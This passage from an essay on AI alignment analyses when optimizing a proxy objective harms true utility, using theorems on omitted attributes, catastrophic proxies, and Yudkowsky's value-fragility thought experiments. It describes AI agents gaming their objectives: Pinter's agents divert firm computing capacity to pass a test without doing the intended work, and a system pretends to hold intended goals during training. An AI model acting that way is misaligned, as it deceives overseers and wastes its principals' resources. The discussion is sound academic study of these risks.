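This version satisfies Compactness, but it is a different claim about the world, that making a community more miserable keeps increasing revenue or engagement no matter how miserable the community already is. This is believable up to a point, since outrage can hold people's attention, but much harder to believe without any limit.

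### Holding things still, or changing the proxy

One of the paper's two remedies is to stop the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the recommender example, if diversity and well-being stay at 6, revenue and engagement can rise to about 3.7 each, and utility goes from 16 to 19.5. A different NeurIPS reviewer objected that this only makes sense in a world where nothing else changes. If the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, the system would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

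The other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually leads to the best state if utility is concave, costs are convex, and each proxy consists of the attributes that are currently most and least sensitive, with the others held fixed. In the example, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 0.25 and well-being with about 0.08, so moving resources from well-being to revenue is an improvement until their sensitivities are equal.

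Neth and the reviewer both point out that sensitivities depend on true utility. Designers who knew them everywhere would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers the cruder rule of stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell when the harm is slow to appear or has several possible causes. The rule also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

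### Two objections to Compactness

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail, because the floors may limit how much is lost. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, utility is x + y and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness lowers beauty to its floor of zero, and utility ends at 4.25 instead of the maximum of 6.64.

Compactness holds in this example, yet people who started with 2 of each end up slightly better off. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the minimum level of beauty is low enough, and the minimum of zero in this example is too high.

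Theorem 2 depends on thorough optimization at least as much as on the shape of utility. If the floor on beauty is lowered to −10, happiness rises from 4.25 to 4.32 and total utility drops to about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.33, however low beauty goes, so the loss is unlimited only if the optimizer keeps sacrificing beauty for ever smaller gains. An optimizer that stopped at 99% of the highest possible happiness, and got there in the least damaging way, would leave beauty at about −0.8 and total utility at about 3.5.

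Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If utility can never fall below zero, every feasible state has a utility of at least −1. These states can't form a bounded set, because lowering all of a feasible state's attributes always gives another feasible state. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's S-shaped version of x + y, described earlier, ranks states just as x + y does and leads the optimizer to the same mistake, yet it violates Compactness.

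This objection is correct about the condition as stated, but a small change to the condition answers most of it. The S-shaped curve breaks compactness only at levels of utility that no state can fall below. At every higher level, the set of affordable states at least that good is the same as before, and so still compact. The three-step proof works for one level at a time, so compactness is required only at levels above the lower bound. Under this weaker condition, optimization with low enough floors takes utility as close as one likes to its worst possible value. On the S-shaped scale, a floor of −10 for beauty takes utility from 0.999 at the best state to about 0.003.

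Cross and colleagues similarly define catastrophe as driving true utility to its lowest possible value. Their paper also covers proxies that include every attribute but get the trade-offs wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, keep true utility between −1 and 1 and compare an optimizer's results with two baselines. The first is the result of acting with no information about the world or about what people want, as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there. The second is the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill, which they expect to be far worse. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. They give conditions under which a very capable system will fall below that threshold unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Neither approach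 requires utility to be unbounded.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes replacing Compactness with two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the state where a proxy optimizer settles has every omitted attribute at its floor, so it can't maximize true utility.

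As a loose justification, Neth imagines the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good settlement would presumably not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

Minimal Balance can fail even when Compactness holds. Suppose happiness takes eight times as many resources, so that the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, and beauty counts double, so that utility is x + 2y. The best state has no happiness and about 3.6 of beauty. Optimizing a proxy that ignores happiness leads to the same state. An attribute can matter to people and still be a poor use of resources at every level above its floor.

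*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the status quo. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. In the example with the original constraint, no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when the starting utility is higher than that and beauty starts above zero. This is true when starting with 3 of each attribute, but not with 2 of each.

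The two conditions correspond to Neth's two measures of loss. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, so the outcome is worse than the best feasible state. Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive, so the outcome is worse than the status quo.

The ideal loss is the most utility people should be willing to give up to learn the true utility function, which is about 2.4 in the example, where they would be learning how to count beauty. The actual loss determines whether they should run the optimizer at all when the only alternative is to leave things as they are.

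Both conditions require less of a utility function than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the present one. The size of a loss still depends on the utility scale, which is a reason to convert losses into resources when possible.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. Theorem 1 establishes that the omitted attributes reach their floors, so the only remaining step is to judge that such a world is worse than the present one, and Actual Balance is that judgment. Neth supports it with the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it. The example is persuasive for research papers, but whether the same is true of friendship, novelty or freedom depends on what people value and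 can't be settled mathematically.

### Where complements and CES utility fit

Theorem 2 assumes that utility is strictly increasing in each attribute, which excludes the functions most often used to represent complements. Under Leontief utility, min(x, y), someone with seven left shoes and three right ones gains nothing from an eighth left shoe.

The function min(x, y) is not strictly increasing, but the proof of unlimited loss never uses that assumption. Suppose x + y can be at most 10 and amounts can be negative. For any u, the feasible states where min(x, y) is at least u form a bounded set, because both amounts are at least u and their total is at most 10. If the proxy counts only x and y can fall no lower than −100, optimizing the proxy leaves utility at −100. If true utility were x + y, omitting y would be harmless under the same constant costs. Complements can therefore produce unlimited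 loss even when costs do not rise.

The number of shoes can't fall below zero, so min(x, y) ends at zero. This is a limited loss on the utility scale but a total loss in resources, since the retained share is zero. An "arbitrarily large loss" in the theorem is different from a "total loss" for an essential good, and neither implies the other.

A more basic problem with CES utility is that, except in the case of perfect substitutes, the usual formula is undefined for negative amounts, whereas Theorem 2 requires a utility function defined for every combination of attributes, positive or negative. The floors in CES utility are effectively fixed at zero, and so is the lower bound on utility. When σ is 1 or less, the function is also not strictly increasing when any good is at zero, because adding more of the others does not raise utility.

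Cobb-Douglas utility on a logarithmic scale falls without limit as a good approaches zero, and a result very similar to Theorem 2 holds for floors close to zero instead of far below it. The same preferences can therefore give a limited or an unlimited loss, depending on which utility function is used to represent them.

Neth's conditions apply to CES utility. With constant costs and a positive weight on every good, the best state contains some of everything for any finite σ, so Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance depends on σ and on how good the status quo is. Suppose a proxy omits one of ten equally important goods. The best state without that good retains a share of the best attainable utility equal to 0.90 at σ = 2, 0.35 at σ = 1.1 and zero at σ = 1 or less. Actual Balance holds only if the status quo already has a larger share.

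This is a reasonable requirement for a weak optimizer in a well-run world. It is much harder to meet for a powerful one, which would make far more feasible than people have now. Suppose the best attainable state has a hundred times the utility of the present, on a scale where doubling every good doubles utility. Omitting one good in ten from the objective would then leave people worse off than they are today only if σ were below about 1.02. At σ = 1.1, their utility would be about 35 times today's level, but nearly two thirds below the best attainable.

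## Whether an approximately right objective gives an approximately good outcome

The theorems on omission concern optimizers that give some attribute no weight. An AI system that learns its objective from many examples of human judgment seems more likely to include something of everything people value, but get each part slightly wrong. The argument that small errors in an objective cause only small losses is a continuity argument, and whether it holds depends on how one measures the error and how hard the optimizer searches.

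### Grace's doubts about fragility

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, defends something close to the continuity argument. Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value each leave out one component entirely, such as boredom, and Grace replies that such cases reveal little about smaller errors. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators almost never produce noseless people. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a system trained on a great deal of data tends to make other kinds of mistake.

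Grace also points out that human values are a region rather than a single point. People probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection happened to go. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the result would be no worse in expectation than a future decided by other people. The dispute is then about how far learned values are from human ones, and how far they can be before the outcome is bad. Grace cannot think of a slight difference in utility functions that would be a disaster. An AI that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, for example, doesn't sound disastrous. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goals during training, since its real goals could be almost anything.

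One weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces and does not search for the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face. When researchers search for the images that most activate part of a vision network, they often get noise and strange patterns that people don't recognize. Learned values might therefore work well in a system that aims for ordinary good outcomes but badly in one that searches for the highest-scoring one.

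Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related reply to an earlier version of Grace's argument. In Turner's view, fragility measures how much the value of the final outcome changes when the motives of whoever shapes it change slightly. This depends on which changes one considers and on the process that leads from motives to outcomes. The same flawed picture of human values could be disastrous in a system that maximizes it and fairly harmless in one that optimizes mildly. The surrounding society is also part of the process. Recommender systems, for example, would have done less harm in a society that already managed such technology well.

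The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds the dynamics into the definition. *Value fragility*, on this account, is the claim that if two agents have slightly different values after reflection, a future optimized very intensely for one of them will by default be worth little to the other. Carlsmith gives several counterexamples:

- One agent wants at least one paperclip and another wants as many as possible. The maximizer's ideal future fully satisfies the first agent, although a future with a single paperclip is nearly worthless to the maximizer.
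- An agent that cares even a little about how things go for others will devote some resources to what they want. This helps most when their wants are cheap to satisfy.
- Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may accept most possible futures, because paperclips and rocks don't suffer.

The general argument for fragility is that two objectives can agree in familiar states but diverge in the much larger set of states that a powerful optimizer can reach. Carlsmith thinks this argument and the usual examples are too imprecise to show when fragility holds. Several theorems make the conditions more precise.

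### When the error is small in every state

Continuity holds if the proxy is nearly right everywhere. Let f be true utility and g the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most ε in every feasible state. Let x\* be the best state according to f, and x̂ the best according to g. Then

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − ε ≥ g(x\*) − ε ≥ f(x\*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because no state has a higher proxy score than x̂. The optimizer therefore ends within 2ε of the best attainable utility. If the error never exceeds 1% of the range of utility, even unlimited optimization loses at most 2% of that range. The 2ε bound holds whether the attributes are substitutes or complements.

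The bound cannot be tighter without further assumptions. Suppose one state is 2ε worse than the best state. If the proxy underrates the best state by ε and overrates the other by ε, the two have equal scores, and the optimizer may pick the worse one.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more informative version, which rearranges to

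loss ≤ [f(x\*) − g(x̂)] + the largest amount by which g exceeds f in any state

Overestimates can do much more harm than underestimates. A single large overestimate can ruin the outcome, while a proxy can badly underrate thousands of excellent plans without doing harm, as long as it rates one of them about right and overrates nothing.

Leaving out something people value can do harm even when the proxy never overestimates utility. In the ten-unit example, true utility is √x + √y, so the proxy √x never exceeds it. The best true utility is 4.47 and the highest proxy score is 3.16, so optimizing the proxy can lose at most 1.31, and it loses exactly that much. The proxy fails because it omits √y and therefore underrates every balanced state.

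### Errors that sampling misses

Designers can compare a proxy with their own judgments only in the states they check, so they rarely know that the error is small everywhere. Cross and colleagues ask what weaker guarantees can rule out. They call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if every optimizer that pursues it eventually brings expected true utility down to η or below as the optimizer's power grows without limit. They call it *catastrophic* if this holds when η is the lowest true utility of any state.

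Their simplest framework has a finite number of states, each with a utility between 0 and 1. In their example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railroad junction as two trains approach. People give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one turn, depending on which, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. If a proxy matched these utilities in the first three states but gave the crash a 1, an agent optimizing the proxy would choose the crash.

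Cross and colleagues prove that if people give no state the maximum utility of 1, catastrophic proxies exist once designers tolerate a mistake in even one state. If each state is a setting of twenty on/off switches, there are more than a million states, so a proxy that misjudges one of them is right about more than 99.9999% of them. If people do regard some states as perfect, and true utility takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must misjudge all the perfect states and at least one other. The more states people regard as perfect, the more mistakes a proxy must therefore make to be catastrophic.

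In the second framework, states vary continuously and so do both utility functions. The designers ensure that if they draw a state at random, the proxy and true utility are unlikely to differ by more than a small tolerance. However small they make the tolerance and the probability, a catastrophic proxy still exists. Cross and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. Flatten the very top and bottom of true utility, by less than the tolerance, so that no state scores quite 0 or 1.
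2. Find a state where true utility is 0 and add a thin spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a thin downward spike somewhere else, so that the proxy still covers the whole range from 0 to 1.
4. Narrow both spikes until a random draw is as unlikely to land in them as the designers require.

The worst state is now the only one with the highest proxy score. If the spikes cover 0.1% of states, a thousand random checks have about a 37% chance of missing them all. The spikes also barely change the average error, so a low average error doesn't rule them out.

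The theorem assumes that states are sampled from a probability density, so no single state has a positive chance of being drawn. Designers who always tested the worst state could rule out a completely catastrophic proxy, but other proxies could still bring true utility arbitrarily close to 0.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard systems optimize. One option is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the very best. Suppose the spikes cover 0.1% of states and a quantilizer picks with equal probability from the top 1%. Its chance of landing in a spike is at most one in ten, whereas a maximizer lands in one every time. The proxy is the same in both cases, which supports Turner's point about dynamics. But a one-in-ten chance of the worst state is still far too high if that state is extinction.

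Another option is to stay close to behavior whose results people already know. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a *base policy*, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a proxy that has a correlation of r with true reward under that policy. For a new policy, with gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75 if χ² is 4, but the guaranteed gain falls to zero if χ² is 9. If a policy moves entirely into a region where the base policy spends a thousandth of its time, χ² is 999. A strong correlation is therefore reassuring only when the new policy behaves much like the base policy. If the base policy is already close to the best possible, any policy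 with a guaranteed gain over it is too.

### How likely the bad proxies are

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not show that training is likely to produce them. They describe their spike as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the designers' test is strict. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. A distribution that favors simpler functions would depend on the language used to describe them, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

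Grace's evidence about faces suggests that learned concepts seldom have bizarre errors. Buckman and colleagues give a reason to expect serious errors when a system instead learns how to act from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Even with unlimited data from a nearly perfect policy, the system may learn little about other policies. There are far more policies than data, so it will probably overestimate how well some of them perform. Most policies are bad, so one that looks best because of an overestimate is likely to be bad too. Buckman and colleagues note that researchers have often seen such overestimation on standard benchmarks, usually together with poor performance.

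An objective with low error on the training data can therefore produce a loss close to the worst case, even without a specially constructed spike. The argument is strongest when errors vary haphazardly from policy to policy. It is weaker for the mild, systematic errors that Grace has in mind, such as a slight preference for satisfaction over joy.

As a remedy, Buckman and colleagues propose *pessimism*, which means scoring each policy by the worst value that is plausible given the data. In its strongest form, pessimism removes the overestimates, and good data about one good policy is then enough. It would be less useful when the objective omits something people value. If nobody recorded how an attribute changed, a system could be very certain about the rewards in its data and still have no information about that attribute.

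### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a small error that could easily arise in practice. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an AI assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

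The model has three states. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, a means gives −1, and an end gives a large reward. The agent can reach the end only through the means, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance. It can also stay at the means indefinitely.

Suppose the end gives a reward of 100 and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. An agent that always moves on when it can earns about 0.1 per step on average. The worst an agent can do is stay at the means and earn −1 per step.

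Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 0.2 instead of −1. Staying at the means then earns a proxy reward of 0.2 per step, compared with about 0.1 for moving on. The optimizer therefore stays there forever, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward.

The error is 1.2 in a single state, while true rewards range from −1 to 100. Average reward falls by 1.1, which is within the 2ε bound of 2.4. But the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1, so the bound doesn't rule out even the worst one. Designers need the error to be small compared with the differences in average reward between feasible policies, which can be much smaller than the differences in reward between states.

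Marklund and colleagues define the error as a blend of a state's true reward and its *value*, which reflects the future rewards the state leads to. For any fixed proportion of value, however small, optimizing the blend produces the worst policy if the goal state is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit. In the example where the goal state's reward is 100, 2% value is enough to produce the worst policy.

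A common way of training AI systems could produce this kind of error. People choose between short samples of behavior, and the system infers from their choices what they find rewarding. If people favor samples that end in a promising position, the system may treat reaching that position as an end in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with comparisons of single steps and unlimited data, the learned reward can match value exactly, up to a constant. They acknowledge that real systems are unlikely to learn such a neat blend, and their theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example. That example does provide the slight but catastrophic difference Grace asked for, although only in an environment designed to make it catastrophic.

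### A wrong weight and a zero weight

In the two-good example, the loss from a wrong weight is easy to calculate. Let true utility be √(x · y), which is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, and let the optimizer maximize x^w · y^(1−w). It will spend a fraction w of its budget B on x and the rest on y, which gives a true utility of B√(w(1 − w)). An even split would give B/2, so the retained share is

2√(w(1 − w))

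The table below gives this share in the column for σ = 1, along with the results for two other forms of true utility. The optimizer is Cobb-Douglas in every case.

| Weight on x | True σ = 2 | True σ = 1 | True σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

When the true σ is 1, using a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 reduces utility by only 2%. Near the best split, moving a little money from one good to the other hardly changes utility, so halving a small error in the weight cuts the loss to about a quarter. The 2ε bound is much looser. With a budget of ten units, the best utility is 5 and the two functions can differ by up to 0.75, so the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 30%.

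An error in the weight does more harm when the goods are perfect complements (σ = 0). The loss then grows in proportion to the error, because every unit moved away from the even split reduces the scarcer good.

Even a tiny weight on an essential good is much better than none. At σ = 1, a Cobb-Douglas optimizer that gives y 1% of the weight retains 20% of the value, and one that gives it 0.1% retains 6%. This supports Grace's distinction between shrinking a component of value and deleting it.

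That conclusion depends on the optimizer having diminishing returns in each good. A linear optimizer that maximizes 0.51x + 0.49y puts everything into x, because each unit of x scores slightly higher no matter how much x there already is. If true utility is √(x · y), this retains none of the achievable utility, just as if the objective had omitted y, even though each weight is off by only 0.01.

Between these extremes, the loss depends on how easily the proxy lets one good replace the other. A CES proxy with elasticity s and weights a and 1 − a leads to a ratio of x to y of (a/(1 − a))^s. The table gives the retained share when true utility is still √(x · y):

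| Elasticity in the proxy | Weights 0.51 and 0.49 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.27 | three billionths |
| infinite | 0 | 0 |

A proxy that overstates how easily goods substitute for each other can therefore do more harm than one with badly wrong weights. Understating substitutability is safer when all goods cost the same. An optimizer that treats two goods as perfect complements and splits a budget of ten units evenly gets five of each. A budget of five could not buy more than five of either good, so the even split retains at least half the value under any utility function that never falls when people get more. With ten goods, an even split guarantees only a tenth of the value, and the loss is large if the goods are in fact close substitutes and one is much more valuable than the rest.

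Cross and colleagues' third framework covers wrong trade-offs in general, where true utility and the proxy both increase with every attribute. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

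A state away from the frontier can't have the highest proxy score, because the optimizer could raise some attribute without lowering any other. Conversely, Cross and colleagues take any state on the frontier and construct an increasing function that reaches its highest feasible value only there.

With ten equally important goods and constant costs, the worst states on the frontier are those where all the resources go to one good. A proxy that includes all ten goods can therefore do as much harm as one that omits nine. But a proxy that includes all ten can reach the worst state in the whole feasible set only if the frontier contains a state where no good can be reduced without increasing another. Cross and colleagues consider feasible sets with such a state rather unnatural.

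### Prices as a restraint

In a market, complementarity can also limit how far an AI agent pursues its proxy. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a score that the owners don't value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the intended work. The agents divert some of the firm's computing capacity to raise that score. Human labor and useful AI work are complements in production, so diversion reduces the demand for labor and lowers wages. Lower wages make each unit of useful AI work more profitable, which discourages the agents from diverting more.

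A second restraint can arise between sectors. In one of Pinter's examples, final production requires both software and devices. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The AI agents in software firms then shift capacity back to useful work. This restraint disappears if the two goods are easy enough to substitute for each other.

Both restraints depend on the agents giving some weight to profit. An agent that cared only about the test score would divert all its capacity, whatever the prices. Even agents that value profit respond less to prices when diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, because in Pinter's model such a loss reduces profits but not the test score.

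## Thought experiments about lives and worlds with one thing missing

No theorem can establish whether a future without novelty, or without anyone to experience it, would be worth having, so philosophers usually imagine a life or a world that has everything except one ingredient and judge how good it would be.

### Yudkowsky's three futures

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes three minds that each have almost all human values and use them to shape the whole future. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but has no subjective experience, so nobody enjoys them.

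Yudkowsky concludes that losing one dimension of value can make the future worthless, but adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value". A utility function with both features could have a few vital attributes that multiply a sum of ordinary ones:

U = v₁ · v₂ · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Omitting one of the x's removes one term, while omitting v₁ or v₂ reduces everything to zero.

In the example of a future without subjective experience, experience has to be a multiplier of this kind. Yudkowsky writes that a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist, which implies that no number of discoveries could make up for the lack of experience.

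The endless replay can lose almost all value even without a multiplier. Suppose there are a million equally important kinds of worthwhile experience, and one kind gets all the resources. By the retained-share formula, the future keeps a millionth of its value at σ = 2 and a thousandth at σ = 3. Goods with these elasticities are fairly good substitutes, and losing any one kind would hardly matter, but the replay is so bad because it loses 999,999 of them.

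On this reading, boredom is the fact that people gain less and less from more of the same, rather than an ingredient of a good future as friendship is. A mind without boredom treats different kinds of experience as perfect substitutes. The thought experiment strongly supports diminishing returns to repetition, but gives little reason to think any single kind of experience is essential.

The mind that has only feelings is harder to classify. It resembles a person inside the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like. Many people who would refuse to enter the machine would presumably still prefer it to death. If so, contact with reality matters a great deal to them but isn't essential.

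In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky makes the weaker claim that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove "most of the expected value" of the future. An expected value depends on both how bad a loss would be and how sure someone is about it. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a world without experience is worthless, and thinks that otherwise it would be half as good as a world with experience. The expected value of the world without experience is then 5% of the value of the world with it, even though the person isn't certain that experience is essential.

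### Novelty as a means

An obvious reply to the endless replay case is that any capable agent needs novelty. A mind that never tried anything new would miss better ways of reaching its goals, so something like boredom should appear in every advanced civilization.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would look for better production methods as long as searching increased the total number of paperclips, and otherwise repeat the best method it knew. As improvements became harder to find, it would spend less and less time looking.

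A simple model shows how much novelty this leaves. Suppose the agent has T days, and after n days of searching its method reaches n/(n + 1) of the highest possible efficiency. It spends the other T − n days producing, so its output is (T − n) · n/(n + 1), which is highest when n = √(T + 1) − 1.

| Total days | Days of searching | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
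| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% |

The agent tries more new things in a longer future, but spends a smaller share of its time on them. This exploration recovers some of the lost value if a future is good in proportion to the number of different things that ever happen in it. But if every day should bring something new, nearly all the value is still missing.

Some critics of the fragility argument stress how much the agent would have to do before it settled down. It would solve hard mathematical problems, study history and invent technology far beyond ours, and its work might fill more interesting books than people have ever written. This seems plausible, but it mostly compares that future with human history so far, not with the best future available. The agent's future could contain more that interests us than our history has and still fall far short of that best future.

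The reply also has to work for every vital attribute. An accurate picture of the world is useful for almost any goal, so beliefs about real things would probably survive as a means. Whether enjoyment would survive is much less clear. Feelings may be an efficient way for a mind to track its own progress, in which case many kinds of agents would have them, but nobody knows whether they are. If value is the product of these attributes and experience is missing, restoring novelty adds nothing.

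### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic account of wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore calls such wholes "organic". One example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. This awareness has great value, but a beautiful object that no one is aware of has comparatively little, and so does awareness of something dull. Most of the value must therefore come from the combination.

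Moore's claim that an unseen object has "comparatively little value" is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim about an unwitnessed universe. Moore reports that people commonly think such an object has no value at all, but he doesn't rely on that view.

Moore judged what things are worth by imagining each one existing entirely alone and comparing the results. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, points out that this is strictly impossible, since a state such as someone's being pleased can't exist without the person. Following the philosopher Noah Lemos, Zimmerman suggests thinking about the state while ignoring everything around it, so that other things don't affect the judgment.

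Moore also distinguishes a part of something good from a means to it. People would lose nothing of value if they could have the same good without the means, but if a part is missing, the good itself no longer exists. Novelty is part of a good life for people, but it is only a means for a paperclip maximizer, which would give it up as soon as repetition produced more paperclips. The maximizer's motives wouldn't matter if it produced just as much novelty anyway, but it has no reason to.

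In Moore's view, a part has the same value in every whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* traces this to the idea that a thing's non-instrumental value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, holds instead that even a part's intrinsic value can vary with the context.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka sets out these two readings of Moore's principle and shows that they can always assign the whole the same value. Suppose knowledge alone is worth 3, enjoyment alone is worth 2, and enjoying one's knowledge is worth 12 in total.

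| | Knowledge | Enjoyment | Extra value of the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each by itself | 3 | 2 | none | – |
| Together, if parts keep their value | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Together, if parts change their value | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

If the enjoyment disappears, the total falls from 12 to 3 on both readings. If the parts keep their value, 2 of the 9 lost comes from the enjoyment and 7 from the combination. If the parts change their value, 5 comes from the enjoyment and 4 from the drop in the knowledge's value.

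*Two kinds of holism about values* (2007) sides with Moore, partly because there is no need to give one thing many different values. That may be right, but the damage from an omission depends only on the totals, so it is the same either way.

Organic unities can also make omissions less serious. Roderick Chisholm, another defender of organic unities, compares looking at two identical beautiful paintings with looking at one of them and listening to a beautiful piece of music. The second pair seems better, even if a painting is slightly better than the music when each is enjoyed alone. Suppose each painting is worth 10 alone, but the two together are worth only 12. Losing one painting then reduces the total value by only 2, although that painting would be worth 10 by itself.

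Chisholm's example also rules out any simple additive score. If a painting is better than the music, it must have a higher score, so adding the same second painting to each would give the two paintings a higher total than a painting and the music. Yet the painting and the music together are better than the two paintings.

### What a comparison between two worlds reveals

A natural way to find the importance of an attribute is to compare two worlds that differ only in that attribute. Shelly Kagan calls arguments of this kind "contrast arguments". Campbell Brown notes in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that many philosophers think these arguments depend on additivity. Kagan's paper *The additive fallacy* (1988) is named after the mistake of assuming that a factor which makes a certain difference in one case must make the same difference in every other.

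Suppose the value of a life is health multiplied by friendship. When health is 10, losing 5 units of friendship lowers the value by 50. When health is 1, the same loss lowers it by 5, and when health is 0, it makes no difference. Someone who considered only people in constant agony might therefore conclude that friendship doesn't matter.

Yudkowsky's cases can lead to the reverse mistake. Each removes one thing from an otherwise superb future, where the loss of a complement does the most damage. Even if the judgment about that future is correct, the same attribute may not have such a large effect in a world like ours. The comparison is still the right one for a powerful optimizer, which might produce a future with vast amounts of everything in its proxy and nothing else.

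### Pleasure and worthwhile activity

Derek Parfit suggested that pleasure and worthwhile activity might have "little or no value" apart and be good only together. On this view, a life of knowledge, love and awareness of beauty is worth little to someone who takes no joy in it, and a life of joy in trivial things is also worth little. If this is right, an objective that includes only one of the two loses nearly all the value of having both.

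Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, calls a hybrid theory radical if neither part has any value alone, and moderate if each has some. Under a radical theory, omitting either part leaves no value, just as a product is zero when one of its factors is zero. Under a moderate theory, the loss may be large or small, depending on the size of the bonus for having both.

Hurka argues that Parfit's view gets much of its appeal from comparing the wrong parts. Someone who eats chocolate while reading poetry has a pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but not the combination Parfit means, which is pleasure in the poetry itself. To find out whether the combination adds value, one should therefore ask what pleasure in poetry or knowledge is worth when the poetry or knowledge is missing, not what the pleasure of eating chocolate is worth.

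Aristotle, for example, presumably took pleasure in thinking he understood the laws of motion, although he was mostly wrong about them. Hurka thinks this pleasure was still significantly good because it was a fitting response to the understanding Aristotle believed he had. In the opposite case, Hurka imagines that Picasso painted only for money and took no interest in painting, but enjoyed love and many other pleasures. Hurka thinks Picasso's life would still have been considerably better than if he had earned the same money by counting blades of grass.

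Both parts then seem to have substantial value alone. A life with knowledge but no joy in it is worse than a life with both, but simple addition also predicts this, because the joy is missing. Hurka doubts that anyone can tell whether the missing joy explains the whole shortfall or whether losing the combination adds to it.

The most serious difficulty for arguments from such cases seems to me to be that ranking lives doesn't show how the goods in them combine, though Hurka does not claim to have refuted Parfit. People can rank the four possible lives: one with both goods, two with only one of them, and one with neither. But if they put the life with both at the top and the life with neither at the bottom, the value of having both could still equal the sum of the goods' separate values, greatly exceed it, or even fall short of it. To tell which is true, people would have to judge how much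 better one life is than another.

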